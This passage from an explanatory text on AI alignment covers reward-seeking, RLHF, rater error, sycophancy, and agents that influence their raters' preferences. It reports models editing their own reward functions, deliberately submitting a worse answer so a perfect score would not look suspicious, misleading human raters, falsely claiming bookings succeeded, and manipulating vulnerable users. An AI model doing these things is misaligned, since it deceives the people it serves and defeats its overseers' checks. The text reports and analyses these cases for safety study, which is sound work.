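All these results concern agents that predict futures and choose the one with the highest value. Training on a reward might not produce such an agent. Alex Turner raised this objection in 2022. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues accept its central point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), agreeing that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward and without reasoning about how its graders work.

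The objection starts from the fact that updates from methods such as REINFORCE only make well-rewarded responses more likely, which doesn't require the model to think about the reward. A summary writer might acquire the habit of checking names against the article. If it later gains access to the file that holds its scores, that habit gives it no reason to edit the file. If it has come to aim at faithful summaries, it has a reason not to edit it, since rewarding itself for editing would make it a worse summariser. This is the realistic agent's reasoning, with faithful summaries replacing reward as the objective.

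Training selects for whatever earns the most reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward during training. If only faithful summaries earned reward, a model that aimed at faithfulness would have scored as well as one that aimed at reward.

The objection is less reassuring if the agent can discover tampering by accident during training. An edit to the score file that earns a high reward makes another edit more likely, whether or not the agent has a goal.

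*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested such a case. Small neural-network agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also received an intrinsic reward for relieving three "needs": to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows with time, and the total drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs. The reward at each step is the fall in the drive, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive, 0.75, minus the drive at the end, and cannot exceed 0.75.

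Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero, and the number of training runs that learned the task fell from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80.

These agents had not found a better way to maximise their reward. An episode that fails the task can't earn more than 0.75 in total, and Metoyer found solutions that earn more than that on all 200 layouts he sampled for the task. An ideal agent would press the reset once or twice and still reach the goal, but the trained agents ended up acting almost at random. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20 runs.

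This supports Turner's claim that training need not produce a reward maximiser. But it also shows that a shortcut can ruin training even when the agent isn't a reward maximiser, so Turner's claim doesn't justify leaving a shortcut in place.

That experiment used hand-designed needs. In a second paper from November 2026, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether a reward found by automatic search would resist tampering better. The search adjusted twelve numbers that set the weight, relief and regrowth of four needs, and kept the settings that best helped agents learn two tasks. The selected reward also helped on a third task not used in the search, although the hand-designed reward helped more on that task.

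Metoyer then trained new agents on the selected reward with a free reset action that had not existed during the search. In a publicly registered protocol, he had committed to predicting a collapse if resetting the needs at the start of an episode would pay. It did pay, and learning collapsed:

| Key-and-door task, 20 runs each | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
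| Runs that learned the task | 20 | 4 |
| Intrinsic reward per episode (ceiling 0.640) | 0.592 | 0.637 |

Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286, so the searched reward made performance worse once the reset was available. Agents trained with it collected nearly all the intrinsic reward they could, but in doing so they lost the much larger reward for finishing the task.

Calling them addicts would be misleading, because near the end of training they pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. They had pressed it more often early on, and their behaviour stayed indecisive. Metoyer therefore treats the fall in success as the main evidence and the press count as weak evidence. The experiment covers only one task, one selected reward and one learning algorithm. Still, it is good evidence against assuming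 that a reward will withstand an exploit because it did well in a search, since a search can't penalise a weakness that never shows up in it.

Current-utility evaluation wouldn't have removed the temptation here, because the reset changes the needs that the reward formula takes as input and leaves the formula alone, much like a delusion box. A planning agent with a fixed formula would still press the reset once or twice, but would then finish the task.

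The question takes a different form for language models, because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons about its grader and then earns a high reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far models act on their beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compared their behaviour. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

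| Version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On a separate set of tests, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that had been trained to cheat on tests. These results are stronger evidence than a high score would be, because a model with no concept of a grader should not respond to changed beliefs about one. But they come from unreleased versions without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking can vary with the context.

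There is less evidence that models go further and tamper with the reward itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of reward hacking and finds a consistent but weak positive signal. In one of them, from 2024, researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. In under 1% of trials on new tasks, the models rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour, but the review questions whether it would arise under natural conditions. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

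Turner still seems right to warn against inferring an agent's aim from the reward that trained it, but that objection no longer justifies assuming that trained language models are indifferent to their graders. Writing current-utility evaluation into the objective also doesn't ensure that such a model will use it, because training may produce a different way of choosing actions.

Even a model that seeks reward may not value it for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek a grader's approval as an end from models that seek it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. A model of the second kind would judge the future by its present objective, like the agent that walks around the user, but it would avoid correction by earning high scores. Their test doesn't distinguish the two kinds, because both act on what they believe the grader rewards.

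## Learning a reward from human ratings

A language model's grader is often a program that predicts how people would rate the model's answers. Training a model with such a grader is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the approval comes from somebody else, it can reflect a standard that the model did not supply. How well the model learns that standard depends on how well the ratings reflect the quality of its answers.

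### From comparisons to a trained model

For the summary writer, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes two summaries of the same article, and a rater picks the better one. The designers collect many such choices.
2. The designers train a reward model, a program that gives any summary a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices well.
3. The designers train the summary writer to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

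Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare pairs of video clips because people gave comparisons more consistently than absolute scores. Each clip was one or two seconds long, and raters took about 3 to 5 seconds over each pair. A rater could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them.

Their reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two summaries, then:

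P(rater prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, this gives 3.32/(3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins. To fit the reward model, the designers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Under the formula, a rater is almost certain to choose correctly when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought that people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that assumption, the 73% becomes 71%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

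The drift penalty became common later, with language models. Stiennon and colleagues used one for their summary writer. The reward for a summary *y* becomes:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model now writes *y*, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a summary has become ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 points.

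The policy that maximises this reward on average multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the model can write only two summaries, which start out equally likely and score 1.2 and 0.2:

| β | How often the fully trained model writes the first summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% |

With β = 1, the model writes the first summary exactly as often as raters prefer it. A weaker penalty turns a moderate preference into a near certainty, while a stronger penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text raters have seen, where the reward model is more reliable.

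If every summary has the same score, the starting probabilities don't change.

### How much a comparison conveys

Suppose the designers know that the scores of two summaries differ by 1 but consider either one equally likely to be higher. They are missing one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. After a rater picks a summary, the designers can be 73% confident that it has the higher score. The remaining uncertainty is 0.73 log₂(1/0.73) + 0.27 log₂(1/0.27), or about 0.84 bits, so the comparison provided about 0.16 bits about which summary is better.

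A rater who approves every summary gives no information about which one is better, because her approval does not depend on their quality. The same is true of a rater who always picks the summary on the left.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback. This figure counts each comparison between two clips as one bit, but a comparison conveys a full bit about which clip is better only if the rater never errs. If the rater were right 73% of the time, 900 comparisons would convey about 140 bits.

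A small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found a similar level of reliability. Annotators compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of them ties. In the other 57 pairs, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 82%. But a language model assigned the correctness scores, so the figure measures how often the annotators agreed with the model, and both could be wrong.

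Asking more people helps if they make independent mistakes. If five raters are each right 73% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Mistakes the raters share don't cancel out.

Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2, and the formula still predicts 73%. A rater's preference for one summary over another therefore doesn't show whether both are bad or both are excellent. Because comparisons don't determine the average reward, Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

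The reward's level makes no difference if the model must write exactly one summary, but it matters if an agent earns a reward at every step and can decide when to stop. An extra 5 points per step would encourage the agent to prolong the task, and a deduction of 5 would encourage it to finish early, although both versions fit the same comparisons. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason, which was that an ending could give the agent information about the goal.

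### Freezing the reward model and training it again

Once the designers freeze the reward model, the writer's own opinion no longer enters the equation for its values, which breaks the circle.

Freezing the reward model has a drawback, because a trained writer produces text unlike anything the raters saw. Christiano and colleagues tested reward models that learned only from ratings collected at the start. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

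If the raters keep their own standard, each new round of ratings corrects the reward model on the behaviour that the last round produced. The reward becomes circular again when the system's output shapes that standard.

Suppose that raters place summaries on a scale from 0 (sober) to 10 (lively), and that left to themselves they would prefer a 2. The model starts at 8. In each round, the raters' standard is a mixture of their own preference and the liveliness of the summaries they have just read, with weight *w* on the latter. The designers then retrain the model to match that standard:

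next level = (1 − w) × 2 + w × present level

With w = 0.9, the level falls from 8 to 7.4 and then to 6.86. After ten rounds it is still about 4.1, but it converges to 2 from any starting point. With w = 1, the next level always equals the present one, so the ratings keep the model at whatever style it began with, even though humans supplied all of them.

Real raters presumably fall somewhere in between. In *The Nature of Preferences*, part of his book on RLHF, Lambert notes that a person's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, while training treats each label as independent.

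Raters may also start from an answer that a machine has suggested. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked entries that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions data. When they had to supply a correction for every entry they rejected, they let more wrong entries stand. The people with the least favourable attitudes towards AI were more accurate overall, although they also "corrected" more entries that were right. A reward model trained on labels like these would learn some of the earlier system's mistakes as if they were human judgements. The reward can therefore become circular even when no AI does the rating and the agent doesn't try to change what its raters want.

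### Evidence of quality, or quality itself

Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. The question of which poem is better has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. RLHF can use the same kind of rating for poems and factual answers.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that the verdict of a representative group settles the matter, somewhat as a legislature's vote does.

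The raters' role affects how designers should treat disagreement. OpenAI's researchers on the 2022 InstructGPT project wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by whether the applicants agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, but not if they are meant to represent the public, because it removes people whose views differ. Coyne also finds that many instructions don't specify the rater's role. A rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own view or the community's.

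The next table takes the examples and roles from Coyne and adds what they imply about a rater's mistakes:

| Question | What the ratings do | Can a rater be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Provide evidence about a fact | Yes, and so can all the raters together |
| Is it offensive to repeat words from a popular song? | Provide evidence about a community's standards | Yes, about what the community thinks |
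| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extend the designers' taste | Yes, if she misjudges what the designers want |
| Should the model take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer? | Exercise authority | Not by the verdict alone, though she may rely on false information |

Suppose a model invents a statistic and the rater approves of the answer because of it. If her approval is what makes the answer good, she hasn't made a mistake, and a model that learns to invent more convincing statistics is getting better at its task. To say she was fooled, we need a standard other than the verdict she gave at that moment. That standard may be a fact or the verdict she would give under better conditions.

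A reader who enjoys the goldfish poem because she believes her daughter wrote it might withdraw her approval if she learned that a program wrote it. This could happen even though readers' enjoyment may well be part of what makes the poem good.

Whichever view the designers take, the usual training step rewards predicted approval. If the reward model can't distinguish a convincing wrong answer from a right one, the model being trained gets the same reward for both. One could instead build an agent that treats ratings as noisy readings of a hidden quantity and tries to increase that quantity. It would gain nothing by corrupting the readings, just as warming a thermometer doesn't help a patient find out whether she has a fever. But the agent would need to know how the ratings depend on the hidden quantity, and it can't learn this from the ratings alone.

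### Separating what people want from how badly they pursue it

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. They assume an observer who sees only her behaviour but knows it completely, so watching her longer would add nothing.

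Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because one can always posit a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. Suppose that a rater keeps choosing lively summaries that contain invented facts. Mindermann and Armstrong give three degenerate explanations that fit her choices perfectly, as they would fit anybody's:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
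| Nothing: every choice has reward 0 | She would make the same choices whatever the rewards were |
| The choices she makes: 1 for each of them, 0 for any other | She always takes the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid the choices she makes: −1 for each of them, 0 for any other | She always takes the lowest immediate reward |

The second explanation uses the same construction as the utility function that makes any policy optimal. A sensible explanation might be that she wants accurate summaries but reads too fast to notice the invented details. Reversing both her goal and her planner gives another explanation, in which she wants inaccurate summaries but makes the same choices.

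A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The degenerate explanations add only a few short instructions to that description, so they are close to the minimum length. The mirror image adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

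The sensible explanation has to include further details, such as how much an irrelevant number sways the price a person will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that these details make it longer than the degenerate explanations, but they present that part as a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write.

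People nevertheless interpret one another all the time, and their interpretations often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Asking the rater whether she noticed the invented fact would help, but her reply is more behaviour to interpret, and it is informative only if we assume she is trying to answer truthfully.

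If we read its scores as measures of quality, the Bradley–Terry formula makes an assumption of this kind. It assumes that a rater is more likely to pick the better summary, and that she makes fewer mistakes as the gap in quality grows. A rater who picked the worse summary 73% of the time would convey the same 0.16 bits to a designer who knew she did this, but a designer who didn't know would learn the ranking in reverse order.

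The designers need this assumption when they treat the reward model's prediction of what raters will choose as a measure of quality, but not when they only want to predict the choice. The assumption is reasonable for most ratings, but it fails where raters make the same mistake.

### Raters who approve of wrong answers

In an early example, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object and only appeared to grasp it. The forum post *When Your AIs Deceive You* attributes the failure to the raters' single viewing angle, from which real and fake grasps looked alike. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. The fix was simple because the designers knew what information the raters lacked.

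In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether something similar happens with text when nobody intends it. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, with bonuses for correct judgements. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten.

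| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Share of judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

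Correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct and raters approve of 80% of the correct ones (an invented figure) both before and after training. With the first row's rates, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct before training and 55% afterwards.

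Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Raters put similar or slightly more effort into judging the outputs produced after training. When models were trained directly on correctness instead, they became more accurate and misled people far less often. The starting models also invented evidence, but raters found the trained models' inventions more convincing. In programming, incorrect programs became harder to read after training and often passed every test the rater wrote. One program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

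The study's "correct" answers to the reading questions came from three to five people who worked without a time limit, so in a sense it compares hurried approval with unhurried approval. This is still a fair test of error, because the passage determines the answer and people with more time are more likely to find it.

The effects may differ in size for larger models or for raters with more time. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human ratings, and counted a program as correct if it passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because their raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests, and it matched the raters' judgements nearly as well as the raters matched one another.

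A common error of this kind is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them instead of being truthful. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in an Anthropic data set were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes increased agreement with users but reduced truthfulness.

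A modest bias can have a large effect. Suppose a user makes a false claim. A reply that corrects it deserves a score of 1.2 and a reply that agrees deserves 0.2, but raters give agreement a bonus of 1.5, so the agreeing reply scores 1.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters then prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Collecting more ratings would only make the reward model's estimate of this preference more precise. If the starting model agrees with the claim in 20% of its replies, full training raises that to 40% with β = 0.5 and to 97% with β = 0.1.

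*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring replies. It also identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biases that come from the rater's state rather than from what the reply says.

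Users' approval had this effect in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

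The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report measurements of how much each change contributed, so its account is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would be.

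Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This test relied partly on the same thumbs-up signal that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking a release over such doubts even when user tests look good.

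In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with flattery that people tire of or regret. But long-term satisfaction is still approval, and a user who never learns that an answer was wrong may stay satisfied with it.

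## Keeping the agent from changing its rater's mind

When an agent's objective is "whatever the rater turns out to approve of" and the agent can influence what she approves of, it may do best by changing her standard. This is similar to an agent rewriting its own utility function, except that the standard belongs to somebody else. It is a different problem from the rater misjudging an answer, which can happen without anybody trying to influence her.

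### Learning the objective while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts the first answer. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", so a child who wants a high total reward hopes to hear "banker".

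In the formal version, the agent's actions and observations make up a history h. The learning process assigns each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the history is complete. The agent then values a plan π at:

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The plan affects how much reward the agent collects, but it also affects the history, and therefore which reward function is used for scoring.

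Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have:

- It is *unriggable* if the average reward function it will arrive at, Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R, is the same for every plan, at every stage. Otherwise it is riggable.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

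Whether the child's learning has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents. If the child is certain that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, either parent's answer reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

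In the third case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking either one gives a 50% chance of "banker", so the child can't change the average result by choosing whom to ask, and the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the result depends on whom the child asks, so the environment alone doesn't determine it.

### A leading question

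Suppose a rater wants either task A or task B, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Doing A earns 10 if she wants A, doing B earns 4 if she wants B, and doing the wrong task earns 0. A neutral question gets a truthful answer. A leading question, such as "You'd like me to do A, wouldn't you?", always gets the answer "A" but reduces the reward by 1, whichever task she wants. After any answer, the agent is certain that she wants the task she named. Without an answer, it still considers the two equally likely.

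| Plan | Value as the agent calculates it | True reward if she wanted A | True reward if she wanted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally and do as she says | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask the leading question, then do A | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Do A without asking | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The agent asks the leading question, even though asking the neutral one would have been better whichever task the rater wanted, and doing A without asking would have been better by 1 in both cases. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty: some other plan is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might end up with. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when one can relabel its reward functions, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best plan makes such a sacrifice. A riggable process may therefore cause no trouble with one set of rewards and a lot with another.

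The agent may also refuse to learn. If it already knows that the rater would say "B", it won't ask, because asking is worth 4 to it and doing A without asking is worth 5. Doing A is worth that much because the agent still gives A half the weight when it has no answer.

In a real conversation, an agent can influence its rater more subtly than by asking a leading question. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that an agent could choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, word the question ambiguously, or pick hypothetical cases that bring out the reaction it wants.

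### Manipulation that leaves the average alone

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process, as another example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. Normally it earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, however, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the agent will be rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

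A stricter condition in Armstrong's 2015 paper rules this out. The agent's actions must leave the expected probability of each objective unchanged *given any fact*, as well as overall. Given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability that the objective is White's victory from 1 to 0, so it violates the condition.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process leads to the same best behaviour, given a large enough set of possible environments. This is only partly reassuring, because the uninfluenceable process may use reward functions that nobody intended. For the child with two independent parents, the construction makes the true objective 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents would answer "banker".

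### Asking what the rater would have said

One can make any learning process uninfluenceable by referring to what would have happened without the agent's interference. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the function that *would have been* there if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one, because its own message carries no information about that.

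In the leading-question example, the designers could define the objective as the answer the rater would have given to a neutral question. The leading question then yields no information. The agent asks the neutral question because it values each plan at the average of its true rewards, which is 7 for the neutral question, 4 for the leading one and 5 for not asking.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid, where one square held money for a banker and another held a stethoscope for a doctor. They defined the correct career as the one the mother would name. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them and went to the money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but earned −0.1 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent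 asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent earned 5.0. These runs illustrate the definitions more than they test them, because the researchers chose the mother's answer as the standard and built it into the counterfactual agent.

The counterfactual agent also has to know what the rater would have said, and someone has to define "asking" and "rater" in terms it can use. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the process while the agent runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to get a good deal right in advance to make the process uninfluenceable, or accept some risk of manipulation so that they can keep correcting it.

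### When the preferences really change

The leading question produced a false report of what the rater wanted. An agent might instead change what she wants, so that her later approval is sincere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a state θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods. She has a reward function R_θ in each state, and the agent's actions can move her between states. The designers have to decide which state's reward function to use for scoring each step.

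In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this −100, but seeing them turns him into someone who rates it +100 each time. If each step is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

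They compare eight candidate objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes converting Bob worthwhile |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Ignores every earlier objection, so even a one-step plan converts Bob |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Locks in the starting preferences |
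| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping her improve her preferences further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the natural course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the present step only | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
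| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the versions of the person that the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

Judging an agent by the rater's initial preferences removes the direct reward for changing them, but the agent can still change them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants to be a poet but would come to hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one after he wants to stop. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective keeps him one, and retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because he will still want the same things.

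Shortening the system's horizon isn't a general solution either. It prevents the system from persuading users gradually, but a system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, which increases immediate engagement but later erodes users' trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

Under ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, a policy qualifies if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing, and if no other such policy is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Suppose instead that a rater prefers sober summaries, but the model could make her prefer lively ones. Both versions of her would welcome fewer spelling mistakes, so the model may correct them, but it may not make its summaries livelier if her current self would rather have no model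 than that.

All eight comparisons assume that the designers know the person's possible reward functions and how the system affects them. In practice they would have to learn both, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that this could be hard. The study followed laypeople's choices about who should receive a kidney in hypothetical cases. The choices shifted within days, and the reason wasn't clear from the choices alone. A designer who sees such a shift can't tell whether to update the objective or average the shift out as noise.

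*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on Carroll and colleagues but starts from the view that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to populations, whose values also drift between generations. I think the first paper is right that a tutor or therapist who changed nobody's preferences would be of little use. But accepting some influence brings back the problem of who decides whether a change is an improvement, which is no easier to solve for a population.

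### Training on users' reactions

Users' ratings are cheap, and a model that talks to the people who rate it has both the opportunity to influence them and information about how to do it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this could lead with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They generated about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users and learned from their feedback, which came from other language models. There were four settings:

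- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful wishes such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim success.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
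- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with views of any kind, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, treating the other 98% properly. It scored much the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

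Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filter caught the lies about the booking, and the trained model instead tried to make the user no longer want the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

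No real users took part, and the advice setting is unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of users are gullible, and the 2% experiment supports this. Paid raters should be harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them. However, Wen and colleagues' experiment with real people shows that models can learn to mislead raters in general.

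Later work with real products has found milder exploits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained partly to earn "Love Reactions" from users. Messages that had earned them in the past often ended with an affectionate goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this signal and to 2.8% with an aggressive one. With the aggressive weight, some replies repeated the word over and over.

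*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that models that predict users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They often don't give one after a clarifying question, so the predictors favour long answers over asking. The predictors also credit a reply for a good mood left over from earlier turns, and for being in a type of conversation that attracts more positive ratings. They are now used only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

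These product findings show models learning whatever happens to accompany approval, which is also how the simulated manipulation began. None of them shows a model changing what users want. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because ratings collected at the end of each conversation would be a poor way to detect a slow change in users' preferences.

### Asking about one action while taking another

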